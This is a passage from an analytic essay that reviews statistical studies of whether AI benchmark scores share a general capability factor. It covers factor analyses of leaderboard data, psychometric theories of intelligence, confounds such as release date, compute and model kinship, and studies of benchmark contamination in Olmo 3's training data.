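Two of the largest studies both used data from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of freely downloadable models, but one concluded that the general factor was an illusion and the other that it was real and stable.

Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The rank correlation between scores on two kinds of puzzle averaged 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two that both involve looking up attributes in a list, and the lowest was 0.11. Parallel analysis gave five factors, but one of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. A model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor represented model size rather than a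 capability.

To separate the two, Kearns built a model in which size influences each ability and scores follow an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But when he fitted the S-shaped version without size data, its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. The change of scale also exaggerates small differences between scores near the guessing floor, where they are mostly noise.

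Two other results in the thesis suggest that the shared factor reflects more than model size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect scale, because models with equal numbers of parameters can differ greatly in how much data they trained on. He also fitted predictions to the lower four-fifths of scores on each puzzle and tested them on the top fifth. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for predictions from principal components of the other puzzles' scores.

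Kearns's model did better still, with an error of 1.16, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant. About 70% of the difference came from one puzzle about the timing of events. This is weak evidence that his three factors generalise better than one large component.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, but analysed their answers to individual questions on all six of its benchmarks. Five of these cover instruction following, mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning about stories and broad knowledge, and the sixth is BIG-Bench Hard. The team specified six possible factor structures in advance and compared them on repeated samples of questions. They preferred the structure with a general factor plus a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark.

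The strength of the evidence for that structure depends on the measure. On RMSEA, which measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, it scored 0.05, compared with 0.06 for a single general factor and 0.09 for six unrelated benchmark factors. The team also tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The preferred structure and the six unrelated factors both scored 0.95, while the single general factor scored 0.90. Knowing how a model did on other questions from the same benchmark was evidently enough to predict its answers, so a general factor added little, and the evidence for one comes from the correlations between benchmarks.

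Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the labels that assigned questions to benchmarks and fitted the structures again, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. A good fit for benchmark factors is therefore poor evidence that each benchmark measures a distinct ability. The most flexible structure, which let the benchmark factors correlate after the general factor was removed, had the best RMSEA, at 0.04, but scored only 0.77 on the left-out answers. This suggests that it had fitted noise.

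Hardy and colleagues' general factor, like Kearns's, rose steadily with the number of parameters, while most of the benchmark factors had little relation to size. Kearns treats the link with size as a reason to doubt that the factor is a capability, while Hardy and colleagues treat size as one of the things that raise it. Larger models may well score higher because they are more capable in general, so the link can't settle whether the factor is a capability.

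The general factor was less dependable for comparing the leading models. The leaderboard ranking and the general factor ranking correlated at 0.86 across all models, but only one model was in the top 1% of both.

### How the sample shapes the answer

| Study | Models | Tests | How the analysts set the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
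| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Revised a planned structure until it fitted | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1 and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six planned structures | 1 general, 6 narrower |

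The number of models affects which factors an analysis can detect, even when analysts use the same rule. With Kearns's 4,395 models and 19 tests, chance alone produces a largest eigenvalue of only about 1.1. The figure is about 1.5 with 156 models and 10 tests, and about 3.5 with 29 models and 27 tests. Parallel analysis could therefore detect minor factors in Kearns's data that it would have missed in the smaller samples.

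The 4,395 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, however. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Their scores are therefore not independent, and a large family with one peculiar strength could produce a factor by itself. The general factor seems less vulnerable to this problem. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis on samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, varying how strictly they removed near-copies, and got very similar results each time.

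The range of model sizes also matters. Kearns's sample ran from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion, and models that far apart in size will differ on almost any task, which strengthens a general factor. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' sample had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They attributed seven of their eight factors to specialised training instead of size, but a sample with such a narrow range could not have shown much effect of size.

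Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73 overall, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. One of these benchmarks, METR's measure of time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another, Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. One remedy for such uneven spans is to analyse each period separately, as Krakauer has done.

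Some of the correlations are also based on very few models, because Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have a minimum of only five in common. Two random orderings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across many pairs is more reliable than any single value, but the gap between 0.68 and 0.79 is small enough that a different choice of benchmarks or categories might change it.

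Factor analysis can find a factor only if several of the tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor based on four tests, three of which measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. Training models to follow instructions tends to make them worse at this, and in that study instruction-tuned models scored lower on language modelling and higher on reasoning. Later analyses mostly left out such tests, so they could not have found the factor even if it still existed.

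Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten well-known benchmarks, which developers have good reason to work on. The researchers also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one component, a picture-based test of abstract patterns, correlated at only 0.09. That figure comes from at most ten models, so the true correlation could be nearly 0.7. Even so, adding more tests of this kind to the ten benchmarks might have produced a second factor.

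Differences in how models are prepared for a benchmark can also add dimensions. When researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing it, the table of scores was close to one-dimensional.

### The Claude component

Burnham based his distinction between the deep and contingent worlds on a principal component analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark scores. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with an average of the scores of the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single subject dominated it.

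If Burnham standardised the scores, half the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.5, well below the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's other analysis. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. Burnham also used only recent benchmarks and well-tested models, which probably narrowed the range of ability, and that would weaken the correlations.

The second component was only about as large as chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, including simulated office work (0.42), two tests of operating a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). Its main negative weights were on understanding video (−0.35), predicting simple physics from pictures (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude,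 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and Burnham named it "Claudiness".

The pattern fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agents and coding. If the pattern is real, a developer's priorities can affect which tasks a model is relatively good at, as well as its overall ability. In a pure deep world, they could affect only its overall ability. Models could still share a strong general ability, with some room to specialise.

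The component is weak evidence about priorities, though. Its borderline size is a lesser problem, since parallel analysis applies a strict test to second components when the first is large. The five Claude models are not independent observations, because successive models from one company have much of their data, methods and staff in common. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, so the component could just as well reflect OpenAI's investment in mathematics and images. The link to coding is also weak, because SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, is not among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights.

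Burnham's method of filling in missing scores may have strengthened the pattern. It used scores from the most similar models, which for a Claude model probably included other Claude models. That would make the family look more distinctive than it was. Restricting the analysis to models that had all taken the same tests would avoid this, but few models have.

Hardy and colleagues provide a rough comparison from open models, where they did not need to fill gaps in this way. The identity of a model's submitter accounted for 8.6% of the variation in scores across all benchmarks. Submitters' strengths on particular benchmarks, the closest equivalent of Claudiness, accounted for a further 3.7%. Most of these submitters were adapting other people's models, so the figures may not apply to companies that train their own. Still, they suggest that real differences in profile between developers can be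 small.

The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out such differences and gives each model a single score. As of 11 November 2026, the leading score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scale fixes GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Under Epoch AI's new Bayesian method, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being higher on the index than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being higher than Claude Fable 5.1.

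For a benchmark with a difficulty of 170, the index's formula predicts that Claude Fable 5.2 would lead GPT-6 Astra by 10 percentage points if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope, and by 25 if it had ARC-AGI's. If Claude models still have the profile that Burnham found, the lead should be larger than predicted on tests of computer use and smaller on advanced mathematics.

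## Explanations of a general factor that need no general ability

For over a century, psychologists have disagreed about whether positive correlations between mental tests come from a single underlying ability. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared how well schoolchildren could tell apart sounds, lights and weights with estimates of their intelligence, and inferred that one general ability lay behind both. Critics have since described several mechanisms that would produce the same correlations without such an ability. Most of these mechanisms could also operate in AI models, and there are some further confounds specific to models.

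### Tests that draw on the same abilities

Spearman's later argument relied on a pattern in the correlation matrix called a hierarchy. In a perfect hierarchy, the columns are proportional to one another, ignoring the diagonal. This is equivalent to *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃*r*₂₄, which must hold if a single factor produces the correlations.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that ten tests could form a hierarchy with no ability common to them all. Each throw of 145 dice represented one boy, and his score on each test was the total of certain dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five. Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 imaginary boys, and the scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, with an average of 1.04 on a measure where 1 indicates a perfect hierarchy. Thomson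 calculated that the true correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of an arrangement with a real general factor. It would take more than 1,000 boys to tell the two apart.

Thomson had not assigned the dice to tests at random, but he later argued that random assignment has the same effect. Suppose there are *N* independent small abilities, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. Test 1 uses a random fraction *p*₁ of them and test 2 a random fraction *p*₂, so the scores have variances of *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N*. On average the tests have *p*₁*p*₂*N* abilities in common, and only these contribute to the covariance. The correlation is therefore

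*r* = *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

The expected correlation between two tests is √(*p*₁*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the abilities that each test uses. Two tests that each use 70% of the abilities will therefore correlate at 0.7. Because the formula is the product of two loadings, √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, a single factor fits the expected correlations exactly. But as the number of tests grows, the number of abilities that all of them use falls quickly toward zero. With forty such tests, the chance that all of them use a given ability is less than one in a million, although every pair of tests still correlates at 0.7.

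In a language model, the small abilities might include carrying a digit in addition, working out what a pronoun refers to, or closing a bracket in a program. Benchmark scores would correlate because the benchmarks require many of the same abilities, and a model that had mastered more of them would tend to do better on every benchmark.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed not to need. In Tredoux's view, a small ability that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson merely divided Spearman's single ability into many parts. Tredoux also objects that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something must coordinate the small abilities, and Thomson's model includes nothing that could coordinate them.

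Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections to Thomson's theory, based on evidence from people. Some very narrow tests depend heavily on the general factor, although a narrow test should use few abilities. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate more strongly than closely related pairs such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards. Brain damage can also cause very specific impairments, whereas Jensen and Eysenck thought the theory predicted general ones.

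Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute between Thomson's model and Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the two and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, suggests looking at the scores themselves instead of the correlations. AI models seem well suited to this, because a tester can run each one many times and average out the noise. If a single factor explained everything, the AI models' averaged scores would lie along a line, while Thomson's many abilities would scatter them in every direction. But the scores would also scatter if each AI model had a general ability plus a reliable strength or weakness on each test, so the method could rule out only the strictest version of Spearman's theory.

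Thomson's model predicts that progress on some tasks carries over to others, which is what matters in practice for AI. Suppose a developer trains an AI model on task 1 and improves every ability that the task uses by one unit. Task 1 gains *p*₁*N* points and task 2 gains *p*₁*p*₂*N*. If both tasks use 70% of the abilities, task 2 improves by 70% as much as task 1, even though the developer didn't train the model on it. In Burnham's contingent world, task 2 would not improve at all. Many small abilities can thus provide general capability if enough of them are useful for an unfamiliar task.

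### Abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's model, the abilities themselves are unrelated. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed instead that abilities become correlated because each helps the others develop. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of memory. They called this mutualism and adapted their equations from models of species in an ecosystem:

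d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its speed of growth, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits were unrelated, with an average of 3, and every *M*ᵢⱼ between different abilities was 0.05. Solving the equation for these values gives

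*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 Σⱼ *K*ⱼ) / 1.05

where the sum now includes ability *i* itself. Each ability reaches about 12 on average, four times what it would reach alone. The total of all 16 limits appears in every ability, so the abilities correlate at about 0.5 and a single factor fits them well. That total is not a single ability, however. One person may have a high total because of memory and another because of language.

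The simulation also produced narrower factors beneath the general one when abilities helped others in their own group more than those in other groups. The results were similar even when about 5% of the links between abilities were negative.

The links *M*ᵢⱼ closely resemble transfer between tasks. Applied to a language model, mutualism would mean that learning to program makes it easier to learn mathematics, and the reverse. If *K*ᵢ represents what targeted training would achieve by itself, the equation also predicts how far an ability develops without that training. With one ability's limit set close to zero and the other 15 left at 3, that ability ends at about 8.6 and the others at 11.4 each. A skill that the developer had never worked on would therefore make most of the progress that the trained skills make.

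Those who favour a real general ability can reply that a common cause fits just as well. Van der Maas and colleagues themselves got almost the same correlations and the same single factor when they removed the links and let the limits correlate at 0.5. In a language model, a common limit might come from its size or the computation used to train it. Ilić and Gignac favoured this kind of explanation, suggesting that models may have a common underlying efficiency in processing information.

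Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, cite several studies of people that support mutualism over a general factor, although van der Maas also devised the theory of mutualism. They acknowledge that some network and factor models are mathematically equivalent. AI researchers can train copies of one model on different skills, an experiment that would be difficult with people. If extra practice in one skill improves others, the skills are linked, or the practice has raised something they all depend on. If it improves no other skill, that is evidence against both explanations, at least for those skills.

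### Processes that most tasks need

In 2016, the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a more specific version of Thomson's idea. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe it, all cognitive tests draw on the same pool of domain-general processes, so scores on them correlate. Tests with similar content also use the same specialised processes, so they form clusters. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) identify the general processes with executive attention, the control of what a person attends to. They deny that the general factor reflects a general cognitive ability.

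In a language model, the equivalents might be following instructions, keeping track of a long text and noticing mistakes. A model that loses track of half its instructions will do badly at software repair, contract review and travel planning, and fixing this would raise its scores on all three.

Kovacs and Conway's *What Is IQ?* treats IQ as a formative construct, meaning that it summarizes several abilities but does not cause them. A cost-of-living index is also formative, since it rises with rents and food prices but does not cause them to rise. A capability index for AI models could be formative too. It would still be useful for comparing models, but "raising general capability" would only describe improvements in particular abilities.

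*Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016) replies that the general factor may be formative in biology but probably not in psychology. Many separate features of the brain could combine to produce it, and it could still act as a single cause of test performance. The equivalent for AI would be a general capability that results from a model's size, data and training methods but acts as a single cause of its performance on a new task.

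Unlike Spearman's theory, process overlap theory also predicts that progress will carry over to an unfamiliar task much more if it came from better general processes than if it came from better specialised ones. A forecaster would therefore want to know which processes had improved, which a single index does not show.

### Models from different years

In all these theories, the correlations come from how abilities work or develop. Scores can also correlate simply because the models come from different years. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of models from each of five years, and scores on two tasks rise by 10 and 8 points a year for unrelated reasons. Each model's scores scatter around the two trends with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 3 points.

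The variance of the numbers 1 to 5 is 2, so the trends contribute variances of 2 × 10² = 200 and 2 × 8² = 128, and a covariance of 2 × 10 × 8 = 160. The noise adds 9 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is

*r* = 160 / √(209 × 137) = 0.95

The correlation between the two scores is zero among models from any one year. It is high in the full sample only because both scores rose over time. Anything else that rose steadily over those years, such as concert ticket prices, would correlate with both scores in the same way. The full-sample correlation also depends on how many years of models the sample covers.

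| Years of models in the sample | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

Models released over two years are thus enough to produce a correlation as high as the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories.

The simplest remedy is to compare only models released at about the same time, but this can also hide real general progress. If a shared ability grew at the same rate in every company's models, models from any one year would have the same amount of it, and their scores would show no correlation. If the models did differ in that ability, noise would still weaken the correlation. With noise of 3 points, the correlation would fall to 0.5 if the ability varied by 3 points between models, and to 0.1 if it varied by 1 point.

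Another remedy keeps all the years but removes the trend from each task. The analyst fits a line to each task's scores by release date, then correlates the residuals to see whether models that are unusually good for their age at one task are unusually good at the other. This also discards any general ability that grew steadily with time. It can still leave a false correlation if progress was uneven, because a straight line then fits badly. If scores on every task began to rise faster in 2024 for unrelated reasons, models from the same period would be on the same side of the line for every task.

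Analysts can also correlate the gains from one model to its successor, but these gains depend on the time between releases. In the example, suppose that half the successors arrive after 6 months and half after 18 months. Scores on both tasks rise more over the longer gaps, so the gains correlate at 0.52 even though the tasks are unrelated. Subtracting the gain that the trend predicts for each gap brings the correlation back to zero. If a positive correlation remained, it would mean that models that improved unusually fast on one task tended to do so on the other. Such a correlation is closer to what co-movement is supposed to show than a correlation between levels is, but it is noisier because each gain includes the noise from two scores.

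### Compute and kinship

Models released on the same day can still differ greatly in compute, the amount of computation used to train them. Epoch AI notes that general capabilities correlate strongly with both compute and release date. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the improvement came below about 10 billion parameters.

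An analyst can adjust for compute in the same way as for release date. If tests A and B correlate at *r*ᴬᴮ with each other, and at *r*ᴬᶜ and *r*ᴮᶜ with compute, the correlation that remains is

(*r*ᴬᴮ − *r*ᴬᶜ*r*ᴮᶜ) / √((1 − *r*ᴬᶜ²)(1 − *r*ᴮᶜ²))

Adjusting for compute may hide general ability, because compute, like model size, may be what produces it. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.75 and each correlates at 0.8 with compute. Adjusting for compute lowers the correlation between the tests to 0.31. If compute does produce general ability, the correlation would fall this far even if general ability were responsible for all of it.

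Adjusting for compute is therefore more informative when a correlation survives than when it disappears. If models trained with equal compute still do well or badly on the same tasks, compute cannot be the whole explanation. If the correlation disappears, more compute may have produced one broad ability, or companies with more compute may also have had more money to spend on training for each task. To separate these possibilities, an analyst needs to know how the compute was used. Scores are little help with that, and outsiders often lack even basic figures. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, could find the number of parameters for only 13 of 39 well-known models.

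Shared ancestry between models is another confound. Retrained versions of one base model share many strengths and weaknesses, and training on another model's outputs can pass these on, even between companies. If 600 models come from 30 bases and the further training hardly changes their scores, the sample contains only about 30 independent cases. With 600 independent models, two unrelated tests would have a correlation stronger than 0.08 by chance about one time in twenty, and with 30 models that threshold rises to 0.36.

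Removing near-copies solves only part of this problem. Ilić and Gignac first grouped models with similar scores, then reached their final sample of 591 by comparing models' names and parameter counts. Two models with very different names could still be built on the same base model. The close agreement between their three samples is therefore only modestly reassuring, because all three may have contained the same model families.

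A stricter analyst would keep only one model from each base, or check whether the result holds after leaving out whole families. But this also discards successive models from one developer, which are needed to measure gains. Related models can also be useful because comparing two with the same base but different further training shows what that training changed.

### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer examined how the general factor had changed by analyzing time periods separately and removing trends. He collected 246 scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most of the scores came from the developers' own reports, and 29 of the models were from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

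The largest complete table had 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming exercises) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. Removing a straight-line trend over release date reduced the first component's share to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71.

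This is fairly good evidence that the shared component is more than a product of release dates, but weaker evidence for a general ability. Krakauer did not adjust for compute, and the sample includes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, a family released together in different sizes. He also found that progress accelerated around the middle of 2024, so a straight line probably left some of the shared trend in the scores.

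Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. He also ran parallel analysis, using shuffled scores as the random tables, but the first and last periods had too few models for it.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share that 5% of shuffled tables exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | Not tested |
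| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | Not tested |

He interprets the figures as the rise and fall of a general factor. In his account, companies first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialise, with new designs, longer reasoning and tool use.

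The first and last periods have too few models to support any part of this account. Scores for three models have at most two components, so the first component must explain at least half the variance. With random scores for three models on four tests, it would explain about 72% on average, and 79% or more roughly a quarter of the time. With random scores for four models, it would explain a little over 60% on average, so the 64% in the last period is about what chance would produce.

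Krakauer also gives the last period a second eigenvalue of 1.88, which he thinks suggests a second factor. That figure is too large, because four standardised tests have a total variance of 4 and the first component's 64% leaves only 1.44 for the others. Judging by the values he reports elsewhere for the middle periods, his second eigenvalues are too high by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. Correcting for this gives 1.41 in the last period and lowers the first period's figure from 1.24 to 0.83. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for a second factor is only descriptive.

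The two middle periods are more useful. In both, the first component explains much more of the variance than it does in shuffled scores, so among models released within about a year of each other, those that did well on one test did tend to do well on the others. But the drop from 92% to 80% could easily be chance. For a single pair of tests, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 with eight models and one of 0.73 with seven is smaller than its standard error. Reliably detecting a difference that large would take more than 50 models in each period. Averaging over six pairs of tests helps only a little, because all the pairs use the same models.

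Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain the drop, since there is almost no trend within six months. That is reasonable for the third period, but the second lasted 13 months. MATH scores rose by 34 points a year over the full sample. If releases were evenly spaced, that trend alone would give MATH scores a standard deviation of about 11 points in the second period and 5 in the third. The trend therefore inflates the correlations more in the second period. Ceilings may also have contributed to the drop, because the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for the best models to differ.

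Krakauer separately tested for a turning point and found one in early 2024 (*p* = 0.004). He added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component's share at each step. Successive values therefore depend on almost the same models, and he warns that the test does not distinguish a gradual trend from a change in structure. The share fell only from 95.5% to 93.3%.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general factor (the first component) from the five benchmarks' scores. The ten correlations between the residuals averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models that gain in one area lose in another. However, removing the component produces negative correlations automatically. When all five tests have nearly equal weights, as they did here, each model's residuals must add up to about zero, so a positive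 residual on one test has to be offset by negative ones on others. If the residuals vary equally on every test, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, which is almost exactly what he found.

The correlations with only the time trend removed do not have this problem, so they are better evidence of specialisation. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.47. This suggests two clusters, one of easier step-by-step problems and one of harder reasoning problems. But because the clusters differ in difficulty, floor and ceiling effects could have produced them from a single ability.

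## Shared training data and training on the test task

Most developers train models on large, overlapping collections of web text. If those collections contain material that resembles many benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks can rise together without any growth in general capability. The rise can be more or less misleading, depending on what the models learned from that material.

### What private test items can detect

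Suppose a model improves on the cryptic crossword test in the invented table. Its training data may have contained exact duplicates of the test's clues, or semantic duplicates, such as a reworded clue with the same wordplay and answer. The developer may have trained the model on the test task, using thousands of other cryptic clues or practice in the test's answer format. Or the model may have learned to take words apart and recombine them, a skill that would also help with anagrams and puns. These explanations can overlap, since enough practice on other clues may teach the broader skill.

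A tester can check for contamination by writing new clues of the same kind and keeping them private. If the model does much better on the published clues than on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the published ones.

| Source of the gain | Published items | Private items of the same kind | Related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Rise | Often little change | Little change |
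| Semantic duplicates | Rise | Often rise | Uncertain |
| Training on the test task | Rise | Rise | Uncertain |
| Learning the broader skill | Rise | Rise | Rise |

Private items are therefore good for detecting memorised answers, but they often miss semantic duplicates. They also cannot distinguish training on the test task from learning the broader skill, because both raise scores on public and private items equally.

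Memorisation is a problem when the training data contains exact copies of test questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the MATH test. Scores rose with the number of copies, which the researchers attributed to superficial memorisation. Outsiders who cannot search the training data sometimes look for signs of memorisation in the model itself. But Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, report that existing methods are close to random guessing when the contamination happened during reinforcement learning. They propose a new method that can detect it.

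### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data, so outsiders can search it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched it for duplicates of items from four benchmarks. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing.

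The team searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For every test item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the researchers took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. One language model judged whether each match was a duplicate, and a stronger one checked the matches judged to be duplicates.

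Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of CodeForces items. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test items, but the usual filters look for shared strings of text, such as 13 consecutive words. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All the filters combined removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

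The MBPP result is more reliable than the CodeForces one. In a check against 190 human labels, the first judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even a 1.4% error rate would produce at least one false duplicate among 100 matches for 76% of problems, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second check. The finding that 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match is more reliable, because a 5.5% error rate could explain only a small part of it. For MBPP, about 40% of the matches sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were duplicates, far more than errors could produce. But the judging model also missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate, and the search skipped 99% of the pre-training data, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

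The other two benchmarks gave opposite results. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles on which the model's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error. The search found no duplicates or even similar problems for MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories, yet Olmo 3 answered 66% of its questions correctly. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the score suggests that the model had learned something useful from other material.

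### What a model learns from duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much duplicates raise scores. They split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) at random, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The training examples included worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. The unseen half served much like a private test set. They also tested the model on a related benchmark for each: TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, for MuSR; ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for ZebraLogic; and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

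| Benchmark | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
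| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on half of the questions raised the score on the other half by 21 points. A tester who compared the two halves would have found a gap of 0.6 points and concluded that the model was uncontaminated. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates left the score between 65% and 69%, so the gain did not come from general similarity of subject or style.

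Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. Training on exact duplicates of MBPP questions mostly improved scores on those same questions, as you would expect from memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic hardly helped, and training on one heavily altered version lowered scores by almost 9 points. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because the model had already trained on copies of about half the test.

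Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it reaches unseen items from the same benchmark but not a related benchmark. They have good evidence, at least for MuSR, that gains reach unseen items, but only weak evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge, another of the related benchmarks, has little to do with logic puzzles. Only HumanEval both resembled its target benchmark and had scores well above chance, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its score by 12 points, or about 2.2 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Practice at writing short Python functions evidently helped the model write others, but HumanEval is too similar to MBPP to show how much further the benefit extends.

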